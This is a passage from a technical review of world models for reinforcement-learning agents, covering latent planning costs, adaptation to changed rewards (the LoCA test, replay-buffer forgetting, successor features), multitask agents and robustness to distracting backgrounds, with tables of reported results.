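Here g_n is the goal at noise level n, f is the model's estimate of the clean encoding, λ_n is a weight and the E on the right is an average over random noise. If the actions can lead to the goal, the model can use what remains visible in g_n to distinguish that future from others. If they can't, its estimate moves toward a different future and the error is large. With suitable weights, the sum over all noise levels plus a constant is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the goal.

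At the highest noise level, the noise hides the goal completely, so the best estimate is the average future and the cost becomes the ordinary latent distance. At very low levels, the model can nearly copy the goal from its input without using the actions, so the cost barely depends on them. The planner therefore uses the cost at middle and high levels.

Hu and colleagues tested this in a room whose dividing wall had two doors. Only one was open, and the agent couldn't see which. They also tested it on 1,011 short tasks in CALVIN, a simulator of a robot arm at a table.

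| Model and planning cost | Success with two doors (%) | Success in CALVIN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent predictor, distance | 38 | 27 |
| S-JEPA, distance | 42 | 32 |
| S-JEPA, likelihood | 86 | 46 |

The last two rows use the same trained model, so they differ because of the planning cost. The two costs did equally well when the agent could be sure which door was open, but likelihood's advantage grew to 44 points as the doors became equally likely to be open. On three standard tasks without this uncertainty, S-JEPA was much faster than DINO-WM's planner but no more successful. On a real robot arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for an ordinary predictor that used distance.

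A better cost function did not let the model plan further ahead. After training on predictions up to half a second ahead, S-JEPA ranked a demonstrated action above nearly all alternatives when the goal was half a second away, but no better than chance when it was two seconds away. The ordinary predictor showed the same decline. Both could rank actions for the two-second goal after training on predictions up to two seconds ahead.

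### Starting the search from learned actions

MuZero's prior limits the search to actions that resemble past behaviour. Most latent planners instead start from random actions and repeatedly adjust them to improve the predicted result. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such a search finds in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze. The planner, H-JEPA, chooses subgoals at its upper levels and movements at the lowest, and improves its plans using the gradient of the distance to the goal.

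The researchers started the simulator from 720 saved states and carried out the plans found after different amounts of search. The robot's real distance from the goal, measured between encodings, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first ten gradient steps of the search. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

They then tested whether the same model could rank plans from different sources. At each of 300 states, the model ranked eight plans from each source, and the simulator showed how each plan turned out. Random choice would find the best of the eight 12.5 per cent of the time. The learned proposals came from a generator trained to reproduce recorded actions, given the current state and the state those actions led to.

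| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real results | Best plan chosen (%) | Real distance after the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0 | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but those actions had been taken without regard to the current goal, so even the chosen ones ended far from the goal. The learned proposals gave the best results because they aimed at the goal and were similar enough to the data for the model to compare them.

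CriticJEPA samples many proposals, improves each with a few gradient steps that keep it close to the original, and uses the model to choose one. Across three separately trained models, success in AntMaze rose from 67.6 to 89.1 per cent, with one twenty-sixth of the computation. Carrying out a single proposal without using the model succeeded only 44.7 per cent of the time, so comparing proposals with the model improved the results. The comparisons made no difference in a cube-moving task, where single proposals already succeeded every time. H-JEPA's search succeeded about half the time on that task.

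Liu and colleagues add their generator to a finished world model. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train the two together. One encoder serves both a network that predicts the next latent state and a network that generates actions, and the loss is

L = L_latent + L_action + λ SIGReg(Z).

L_action trains the second network to turn random noise into the recorded actions. It also trains the encoder, so the latent state has to contain the information needed to choose an action. A linear readout recovered the robot's joint state and actions better from LeWAM's latent states than from LeWorldModel's, with average R² about 0.2 higher for each.

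Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. The gap was widest in Transport, a manipulation task, at 83.3 against 2.8 per cent. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, LeWAM succeeded in 46.2 per cent of episodes and LeWorldModel in 10.9 per cent, and LeWAM produced plans about 32 times faster. The two systems differ in how the encoder is trained, where the candidate plans come from and how the search works, so the comparisons don't show how much each difference contributed. The distant goals also lay on recorded trajectories, where imitating the data is a good strategy. Fu and colleagues therefore show that learned actions make planning more effective near the data, but not that the agent can plan well beyond it.

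### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks further from their training data. The models train only on expert recordings of four standard tasks, and the benchmark tests them on eight variants of those tasks. In the Push-T recordings, the expert moves toward the block in order to push it, and seldom moves away from it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a target without touching the block. Statistical checks confirm that the individual positions, angles and actions in the variants remain within the range of the training data.

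A model trained on recordings of an expert can predict what happens next without using the actions it receives. If the expert always moves right in a certain place, the model can learn to predict that the agent will be further right, and make no errors. Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by keeping the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. It changed less in places where the goal had strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. The shortcut would produce this pattern, though low sensitivity to actions doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

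The study covers three latent-prediction models (LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and one trained with inverse dynamics) and two image-generating models (DriftWorld and IRASim). Both families failed on some of the new goals. Their prediction errors can't be compared directly, because the latent models' errors are distances between encodings and the image models' errors are differences between images. The study includes no model trained on rewards and values, so it can't rank all the prediction targets.

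To separate some causes of failure, the researchers also trained predictors that received the true positions and angles instead of images. On the four new tasks that involved only free movement, these predictors planned as well as on the original task or better. On the four that required contact with objects, such as stacking or pulling out a peg, they succeeded less often, and their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger. Poor image encoding can't explain these failures, since the predictors didn't use images. The most likely cause is that the training data contained too few of the relevant contacts for the predictors to learn their effects.

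In the two-room task, by contrast, only the agent's position changes, and the new goals involve only familiar positions. Predictors with access to the true position kept planning well, so the recordings contained enough information. The models that learned from images planned worse, even though their prediction errors were lower on the new task than on the original. The fault must therefore lie in what they learned to represent or in how the planner measured distance in that representation. Success fell among both latent-prediction and image-generation models, so the result does not favour either approach.

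Nam and colleagues explain the difference between free movement and contact by how many things each prediction depends on. While a gripper is not touching a cup, the cup's next position depends only on the cup, so a model that has learned this can predict it correctly even for combinations of gripper and cup positions it has never seen. During contact, the result depends on the position, angle and force of both objects, so a new combination may require knowledge that the data don't contain. Nam and colleagues prove that a model can handle new combinations if the inputs relevant to each part of the prediction are familiar and the model has learned those separate relationships correctly. Low error on expert recordings does not guarantee the second condition, because a model that ignores actions can also have low error.

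## Which models adapt when the reward changes?

When only the reward changes, everything an agent has learned about the dynamics remains true, so an agent with a world model should be able to plan for the new reward without relearning what its actions do. In tests from 2020 and 2022, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 did not manage this even on small problems. Later researchers fixed two of them without changing their prediction targets, so a failure to adapt doesn't always mean that the model predicts the wrong thing.

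Claims about adaptation also differ in what the agent gets after the reward changes. In zero-shot transfer, it receives the new reward or a description of the new task but collects no new experience before evaluation. In fine-tuning, it acts in the new task and keeps training on the experience it collects, so a good score may show only that the agent learns quickly.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

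van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted a method that neuroscientists use to detect model-based behaviour in people and rodents. Their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test uses an environment with a goal at each end, here called the left goal and the right goal. The agent earns nothing anywhere else. Around the left goal is a zone that the agent can't leave once it has entered. The test has three steps:

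1. The agent trains across the whole environment. The left goal pays 4 and the right goal pays 2.
2. The left goal's reward falls to 1, and nobody tells the agent. Every episode now starts inside the zone around the left goal, so the agent sees the new reward but nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The researchers start the agent outside the zone and check whether it now heads for the right goal. They then let it train across the whole environment and measure how long it takes to change its behaviour.

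Changing the reward in one place changes the best action almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.97, the left goal is better at first unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than the right one. After the change, the right goal is better unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than the left one. A model-free agent has no new experience outside the zone, so it has no basis for acting differently there. An agent with an accurate model can work out the new route before it leaves the zone.

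The score, called the LoCA regret, is

Σ_i (1 − f_i) Δ,

where f_i is the fraction of episodes in the i-th evaluation that reach the right goal in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that adapts fully during step 2 scores 0. In a small grid world, a simple planner with a table for a model did so even when it learned slowly or had to cope with irrelevant features.

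van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The hilltop was the goal whose reward fell, and the other goal was to be almost stationary at the bottom. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for a model-free agent called Sarsa(λ). MuZero therefore adapted faster than the model-free agent but still needed new experience outside the zone. Doubling the number of search simulations made little difference. PlaNet could not learn even the original task, so it received no score.

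Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They compared the agent's average return during step 2, from starting points across the environment, with the best possible return. Neither PlaNet nor DreamerV2 adapted on a task in which the agent sees only camera images and has to move a two-jointed arm to one of two targets.

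### Why the agents failed

To find possible causes, Wan and colleagues built three simple agents that store their models in tables. All three learned the original grid-world task about equally fast, but only one adapted.

| Agent | What its model predicts | Which state's value it updates when planning | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | Reward and state one step ahead | One chosen at random | Yes |
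| mb-1-c | Reward and state one step ahead | The current one | No |
| mb-2-r | Total reward and state two steps ahead | One chosen at random | No |

The agent mb-1-c has a suitable model but doesn't use it in enough states. During step 2 it visits only the zone, so its value estimates everywhere else still reflect the old reward. Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero has a similar problem. Its value targets include estimates that its search stored when the agent visited each state, and those for states outside the zone don't change when the reward does.

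The fault in mb-2-r is its prediction target. The model receives only the first of the two actions as input, so its predictions hold only if the agent chooses the second as it used to. Suppose the agent is in a corridor of numbered squares, with the left goal beyond square 1, and its old policy moved left except for occasional random moves. If it tries moving right from square 5, it reaches square 6, and the old policy then takes it back to 5. The model learns that moving right from 5 leads to 5 two steps later, while moving left leads to 3. It contains no route to the right goal, so planning cannot find one. Its predictions still match the data, except where the agent's second move was random.

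In the experiment, mb-1-c and mb-2-r mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better because it still walked to the left goal and collected the reward of 1.

van Seijen and colleagues had already measured how much this dependence on the old policy matters, using agents that updated only the current state's value. The table gives the regret in steps.

| Steps ahead that the model predicts | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
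|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead made the agent learn a single task faster but adapt much more slowly. A comparison based only on how fast agents learn one task would rank the agent that adapts worst highest. MuZero's value targets also add up several steps of reward earned by past behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that this may be why MuZero did not adapt well, but they did not test this by removing those targets.

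PlaNet and DreamerV2 avoid this dependence because they predict one step at a time and take each action as input. They adapted poorly because of the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the model trains. After the change, the buffer still held many records of the left goal giving a reward of 4, so the model continued to overestimate that reward. When the researchers emptied the buffer at the moment of the change, the model learned the new reward correctly but could no longer predict rewards in the rest of the environment. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on new data loses what it learned from old data. Using a smaller buffer therefore removes outdated rewards but also discards records that are still correct.

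Wan and colleagues avoided the dilemma with a linear version of Dyna, in which learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others. It adapted in Mountain Car even when half of its moves had random effects. A version with neural networks did not adapt well at any buffer size.

### Forgetting only what has changed

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed which old experience the replay buffer deletes. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record when full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one. To define neighbourhoods, they first train a network on random exploration so that states one action apart get similar encodings. New experience near the left goal then replaces outdated records of that goal without changing the rest of the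 buffer.

With this rule, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible return after the change. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer. In Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits the model by grouping states according to their rewards during early exploration. Each group has its own reward predictor and list of records. When an unfamiliar reward appears in a group, the agent clears that group's list and retrains only its predictor. PlaNet and Dreamer adapted much faster with this method than with local forgetting, and used about as much computation as the ordinary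 agents. They still adapted faster when the rewards were noisy and when the zone around the changed goal also became slippery.

Neither result shows that the agents would adapt when a task needs long plans, because both methods need early exploration that covers the environment and the arm could reach a target in about 25 actions. The test also suits partial models unusually well. Alver and colleagues found that in every run the agent formed three groups, one for each goal and one for everywhere else. An environment where rewards vary gradually might not divide so neatly.

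These repairs left the prediction targets unchanged, so learning to predict images was not why PlaNet and DreamerV2 had failed. LoCA also does not test whether a latent state contains the information needed for an unforeseen reward. The two goals already gave different rewards in the original task, so even a model trained only on rewards had to tell them apart, unlike the model in the two-room example. The four LoCA studies date from 2020 to 2024 and do not test newer agents such as TD-MPC2 and Dreamer 4, which may not fail in the same way. However, a larger network would not by itself remove outdated rewards from a buffer.

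### Exploring before any reward is known

An agent can prepare for unknown tasks by collecting varied experience without rewards. Ramanan Sekar and colleagues did this in 2020 with Plan2Explore, which uses Dreamer's world model. Alongside the model, they train several small networks to predict the encoding of the next image. The agent's only reward during exploration is the disagreement among these predictions,

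d_t = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ μ_k − μ̄ ‖²,

where μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average of all K. Disagreement is high where the networks have seen little data, and Plan2Explore plans in imagination to reach such places. Random static on a television should not attract it for long, because with enough data all the networks predict the same average picture.

When a task arrives, Plan2Explore labels its stored experience with the task's reward, trains a reward predictor and then trains a policy in imagination. This is called zero-shot because the agent takes no further steps in the environment, though it still needs training. On simulated robots with camera images, Plan2Explore came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout. In a separate fine-tuning test, it also collected a small amount of experience with rewards.

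Sekar and colleagues trained an ordinary Dreamer model while a two-legged robot learned to run forward, then used the model to train policies for running backward and for flipping. These policies did poorly, while policies trained with a model that had learned from Plan2Explore's data did well. Since both models learned to reconstruct images, the difference came from their training data.

### Predicting discounted future features

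A further prediction target makes new rewards cheap to evaluate. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed predicting how often an agent will visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. André Barreto and colleagues extended this idea to successor features in 2016. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the robot has just washed a cup or stacked a plate, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = w · φ. For a policy π, the agent learns the discounted sum of future features,

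ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ_t + γ φ_{t+1} + γ² φ_{t+2} + … ],

using the Bellman update with features in place of the reward. The value of an action under any weights w is then

Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a).

Suppose that, from a certain state, a washing policy has ψ = (8, 1) for cups and plates, and a stacking policy has ψ = (2, 6). If the reward is 1 per cup and 0 per plate, the policies have values of 8 and 2, but if only plates are rewarded, the values become 1 and 6. The agent can switch to the better policy without a rollout or any training. It can also combine the policies by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy. If the predictions are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy.

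The chosen policy may still be far from the best possible one. If each cup and each plate earns a reward of 1, the two stored policies are worth 9 and 8, but a policy that alternated between the chores might achieve (6, 5), worth 11. The agent can't work out the value of this third policy from the successor features of the other two. Successor features depend on a policy, as the two-step model did, but here the dependence is explicit. In the LoCA test, an agent that had stored only its original policy would correctly lower the value of going left, but would have no stored policy for reaching the right-hand goal from most places. Successor features also become wrong if the dynamics change, and they can't represent a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, such as a reward for breaking no glasses when φ has no feature for glass.

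Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, remove the need to choose features and store a few separate policies. They learn a whole family of policies, each with a code z, and two networks, F and B. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much discounted future time the agent will spend in s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the data. Given a new reward r, the agent computes

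z = E[ r(s) B(s) ]

over recorded states and then chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This is zero-shot in a stricter sense than Plan2Explore's, because nothing needs training after the reward arrives. If the networks were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for any reward.

In practice, z has a limited length. In an environment with 100 states, each state's reward can vary independently. If z has 50 numbers, at least 50 independent patterns of reward have no effect on it, so the agent can't distinguish tasks that differ only in those patterns. The method also needs data from the relevant parts of the environment and enough states labelled with rewards to estimate z. Like successor features, it assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

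### One model for many tasks

Training on many rewards is another way to prepare for new ones. Hansen and colleagues trained a single TD-MPC2 agent on 80 tasks, 30 with simulated bodies such as walkers and 50 from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The agent learned from 545 million steps collected by 240 single-task agents. Each task has its own learned vector, which every part of the agent receives as input. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with one million parameters to 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million.

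These scores are from the training tasks, so they show that one model can learn many skills but not that it can transfer them. In a separate transfer test, Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned it for 20,000 steps on each of ten others. It scored about twice as high as an agent that learned from scratch. The fine-tuning updated the whole network on new experience with rewards, although the result is often called few-shot learning. Some of the ten tasks also involved new objects, so the test doesn't measure adaptation to a new reward alone.

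Sharing a model can help some training tasks more than others. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, a single agent for 26 Atari games, and compares it with 26 specialised agents. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median, which suggests that large gains in some games raised the mean while the typical game did not benefit.

Newt (2025), from the developers of TD-MPC2, is a world-model agent that learns from language instructions on MMBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) adds 427 hours of video with recorded actions and rewards to the benchmark, along with ten tasks reserved for testing transfer. The tasks range from walking and handling objects to navigation and arcade games.

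*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such an agent needs to plan. Its agent, MR.Q, learns to predict its next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end. MR.Q uses these predictions only to train its encoder, and chooses actions with an ordinary model-free policy. On the 200 tasks, it learned faster than Newt and reached a similar final score. The researchers then tested both agents on 28 tasks left out of training. The table gives average normalised scores.

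| Steps of fine-tuning on each new task | Newt | MR.Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 200,000 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

MR.Q led at every stage and finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks, but neither agent could do much on a new task before fine-tuning, which produced most of the final score. Both agents had trained on the 200 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training helped.

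The result is good evidence that strong multitask performance doesn't require planning, but weaker evidence that predictive learning explains MR.Q's lead over Newt. A model-free agent with no encoder or predictive losses also matched or beat Newt in the four groups of tasks where Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested it. MR.Q beat this simpler agent in three of the groups, so prediction probably helped, but removing the encoder changed the network as well as the training loss. Clearer evidence for prediction comes from a smaller experiment, in which adding predictive learning to PPO improved its results on two simulated robots at all four network sizes tested.

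### Adding tasks without losing old ones

Fine-tuning on a new task can destroy skills the agent already has. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, published a method for adding several tasks to a trained TD-MPC2 model at once. Their method, MACR, works as follows:

1. The agent explores each new task briefly with random actions.
2. It finds the old task whose vector best predicts the new task's dynamics, and separately the one whose vector best predicts its rewards and values. For making a walker run, it chose walking backward for the dynamics and running backward for the rewards.
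3. It trains on all the new tasks together. At the same time, it trains on a few stored episodes from each old task to reproduce the original model's outputs.
4. It limits how the weights can change. It splits selected weight matrices into W ≈ U C Vᵀ, keeps U and V fixed and adjusts only C.

Shen and colleagues took a model trained on 70 tasks, added ten more tasks, and measured how much of its average score on the original 70 it retained.

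| Method | Score kept on the 70 old tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning with stored episodes from old tasks | 42.0 ± 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changing important weights | 86.0 ± 1.3 |
| MACR | 93.5 ± 3.9 |

The penalty on changing weights protected old skills but left the agent poor at learning new ones, while replaying stored episodes had the opposite effect. MACR averaged 73.4 out of 100 on the new tasks after 100,000 steps on each. Reproducing the original model's outputs mattered most for retention. Without it, the average score on the old tasks fell from 43.5 to 17.1.

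Shen and colleagues separately report zero-shot scores, measured after step 2 and before any weights change. MACR did best here too, but the agent had already explored the new task and seen its rewards, so these scores are not zero-shot in the sense used above. The benefit of choosing old task vectors is less certain than the benefit for retention. After training, the score on the new tasks was 73.4 ± 6.9 with this choice and 67.4 ± 6.6 without it, each from only three runs. The usefulness of borrowing from old tasks also depends on how well the agent performs them. Making a one-legged robot hop forward remained difficult, and before adaptation the original model had scored only 0.22 out of 1 at making the same robot hop backward.

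## Which models cope with new layouts, appearances and dynamics?

A new environment, unlike a new reward, can make some of what an agent has learned about what its actions do false. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can still succeed if its model has learned regularities that hold in every kitchen, for instance that counters block its path wherever they stand.

### Adding prediction targets to MuZero

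*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) varied the prediction target inside a single agent, MuZero. It tested the agent on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels with different maps, terrain and backgrounds. For each game, an agent trained on 500 levels for 30 million frames, then played unseen levels.

The researchers added one of three losses to MuZero's own: image reconstruction, a contrastive loss, or latent prediction with a slow target network. The reconstruction loss included an extra penalty for the worst pixel, to make the model represent small objects. They also built a model-free Q-learning agent with the same network, and a version of it that learned a MuZero-style model but did not plan with it. Scores in the table can range from 0 to 1.

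| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with latent prediction | 0.64 |

Planning with the model raised the score by 0.05, and latent prediction added a further 0.14. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched the ordinary version's final score using a third of the data. Anand and colleagues also compared agents that were equally good on the training levels, and those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels, so the extra losses did more than speed up learning.

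The extra losses barely helped with only ten training levels, but made a large difference with 100 or more. Ten levels may be too few for any loss to separate what all levels share from what is specific to each. Researchers who test an agent on a single fixed environment could therefore miss the advantage of a better prediction target.

These results count against training on rewards and values alone, but they don't contradict the theory of value equivalence, which covers what a model has to get right and not whether rewards are enough to teach it. Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder on MuZero's latent states to find out what the model had failed to learn. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the decoder could locate the player's character in the present but not five steps into a rollout. With the reconstruction loss, it could do both. The character's position plainly matters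 for the score, so MuZero's model seems to have lost information that its own task required. The comparison covers only two games and relies on inspecting images by eye. All the improved agents also kept MuZero's original loss, so the study supports adding a target to rewards and values but doesn't test replacing them.

### A weaker effect on new tasks

Anand and colleagues found that the prediction target mattered least when the reward changed, contrary to what the two-room example suggested. They trained agents on 10 or 45 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and tested them on tasks with new rewards, before and after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

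| Test on new tasks | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks, no fine-tuning | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| 10 training tasks, fine-tuned | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| 45 training tasks, no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| 45 training tasks, fine-tuned | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

Reconstruction made almost no difference without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it led to slightly higher final success, but the agents didn't learn any faster. Contrastive and latent prediction losses didn't help either.

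Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The data came from agents pursuing the old tasks, so it may not have covered what the new tasks required. MuZero's loss may also have led the model to represent mainly features of the old tasks, which would be a weakness of value equivalence. Finally, an agent has to discover a new reward by exploring before any model can help it plan. If exploration was the main obstacle, the experiment could not have shown the benefit of a better model.

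### Planning through an unfamiliar maze

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether planning with a latent model generalises better than a policy learned without one. They created 23 datasets of recorded movements in two navigation environments and compared six methods, none of which used rewards. Five of the methods learn policies. The sixth, their own PLDM, trains a model by latent prediction and uses MPPI to search for actions that minimise the latent distance to a goal image.

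One environment has two rooms joined by a door. In the first dataset, many recordings pass through the door. In the second, none do, but the agent still has to reach goals in the other room. The table gives success rates, in per cent, after training on 3 million steps.

| Method | What it learns | Ample, varied data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | To imitate actions that led to a goal | 86.0 | 8.4 |
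| CRL | Which goals an action makes reachable | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL | The value of each action for each goal | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | To choose subgoals and reach them | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | To move in any direction in a latent space where distance counts steps | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM | To predict its next latent state | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM came last when data were ample. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the other methods can learn how to behave from good recordings, while PLDM uses them only to learn dynamics. PLDM did better when data were scarce, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps. HILP coped perfectly when door crossings were missing from the training data, but it needed more data than the other methods.

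The ranking changed in the second environment, where a ball rolls through mazes. All six methods could solve a single fixed maze every time. The researchers then trained them on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and tested them on new ones. PLDM generalised best, succeeding after training on as few as five layouts, when the other methods failed. The other methods' success rates fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes, but PLDM's did not. One plausible reason is that a wall stops the ball the same way in every maze, so a model of short movements stays useful, while the right direction toward a distant goal depends on the whole layout.

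PLDM also adapted to a new task in the two-room environment. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of its planning cost so that it moved away from a pursuer instead of toward a goal. Without further training, it escaped more often than HILP, whose direction of movement they also reversed. They could not test the other four methods on this task because those methods can only reach goals.

These experiments are good evidence for planning in new layouts, although decisions took about 100 times longer. They don't isolate the effect of the prediction target, because none of the competing methods planned with a model trained on images or rewards. Moving a ball through a maze is also far simpler than handling objects with a robot, and latent models failed at the contact tasks in the AnyGoal benchmark even when the individual positions were familiar.

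### Distracting backgrounds

A change of appearance can make a model fail if it has learned to represent the wrong things, even though such a change should be easier to handle because the same actions still work. The Distracting Control Suite tests this by playing videos behind a simulated robot, changing the robot's colours and moving the camera, while keeping the task the same. Researchers can reserve some videos for testing, so that the agent faces backgrounds it has never seen.

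A model that reconstructs images has to encode the video to lower its loss. One remedy is to train for bisimulation, which treats two situations as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and equivalent futures. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a loss for neural networks. Their method, DBC, trains an encoder so that the distance between two latent states matches a behavioural distance of the form

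d(x, y) = c_R |r_x − r_y| + c_T D(next_x, next_y).

Here r_x and r_y are the rewards that follow observations x and y, D measures the difference between the distributions of their next latent states, and c_R and c_T are weights. If x and y show the same robot in front of different videos, both terms should be zero, so the encoder learns to map x and y to the same latent state.

The method has a weakness when rewards are rare. If every reward in the data is zero, the first term is zero, and an encoder that maps everything to one point makes the second term zero too. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) traces failures of such methods to this dependence on rewards and to underconstrained dynamics models.

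It is also unclear how much the distance itself contributes. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of this type, all added to a model-free agent, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. Most of the methods also use latent prediction, reward prediction or normalisation. When only the distance loss shaped the encoder, it helped marginally. The method that did best on non-image tasks succeeded largely because of latent prediction and normalisation. The paper also found that greyscale videos, a common test for these methods, added little difficulty.

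Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, pursue bisimulation without computing distances. Their method, VIBES, replaces the model-learning part of Dreamer and maximises the sum over time of

log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log p*(z_t | history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t).

The first term is the model's prediction of the latent state z_t from the previous latent state and action. The second is an adversary p*'s prediction of the same latent state from everything the agent has seen and done. Suppose the encoder keeps the position of a moving arm but drops its speed. The adversary can work out the speed from earlier images and predict the next position better than the model can, so the objective is lower than it would be if the encoder kept the speed. The third term makes the encoder keep whatever determines the reward.

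An encoder that keeps the whole image, including the background, would also satisfy this objective. The pressure to discard the background comes from the latent state, a fixed-length vector with added noise that can hold only limited information.

The table gives average returns on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with new background videos, after 500,000 steps. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals from five runs.

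| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| VIBES's network trained by reconstruction | 417 ± 49 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The first three agents share an architecture, so differences in their scores are evidence about the training objective. Without the adversary, VIBES predicts only its next latent state and the reward, but it keeps two thirds of the advantage over reconstruction. However, reconstruction did about as well at making a cheetah-like robot run, and somewhat better at making a two-legged robot walk. Latent prediction does not guarantee robustness either, since the latent-prediction agent that Li tested failed when coloured balls moved in the background.

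Freed and colleagues also tested robot-arm tasks in front of photographed rooms, which stayed still during each episode. VIBES and DreamerV3 did about equally well, although DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters. When the researchers compared latent states across episodes of the cube-lifting task, 41 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours in DreamerV3 showed the same room, compared with 8 per cent in VIBES and about 1 per cent expected by chance. DreamerV3 had encoded the rooms but had enough capacity left to do the task.

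VIBES gains this robustness by discarding whatever doesn't affect its training reward, but Freed and colleagues note that the agent then has to relearn its representation when the reward changes. For example, DreamerV3's memory of the room didn't help it lift a cube, but a robot would need that memory if it were later told to go to the blue room.

### When the distraction is predictable

Predictable distractions can be harder for a world model to ignore than random noise, because the model can lower its error by learning to predict them. A shadow, for example, moves in a complicated but entirely predictable way as its owner moves. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) tested this kind of distraction by placing one of 2,500 grids of coloured squares behind a simulated robot. The time and the robot's last action determined which grid appeared.

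Their remedy, policy-shaped prediction (PSP), keeps Dreamer's reconstruction loss but gives each pixel i a weight:

Σ_i W_i (x̂_i − x_i)².

PSP sets the weights by measuring how much a small change in each pixel would change the policy's action. It then averages the result over each object, which a pretrained network identifies. A tenth of the weight stays evenly spread over the image, because an untrained policy's responses don't yet indicate which pixels matter. The weighting addresses the problem of a small ball vanishing from a reconstruction, provided the policy already responds to the ball. PSP also trains the image encoder to discard information about the last action, which the model already receives as an input.

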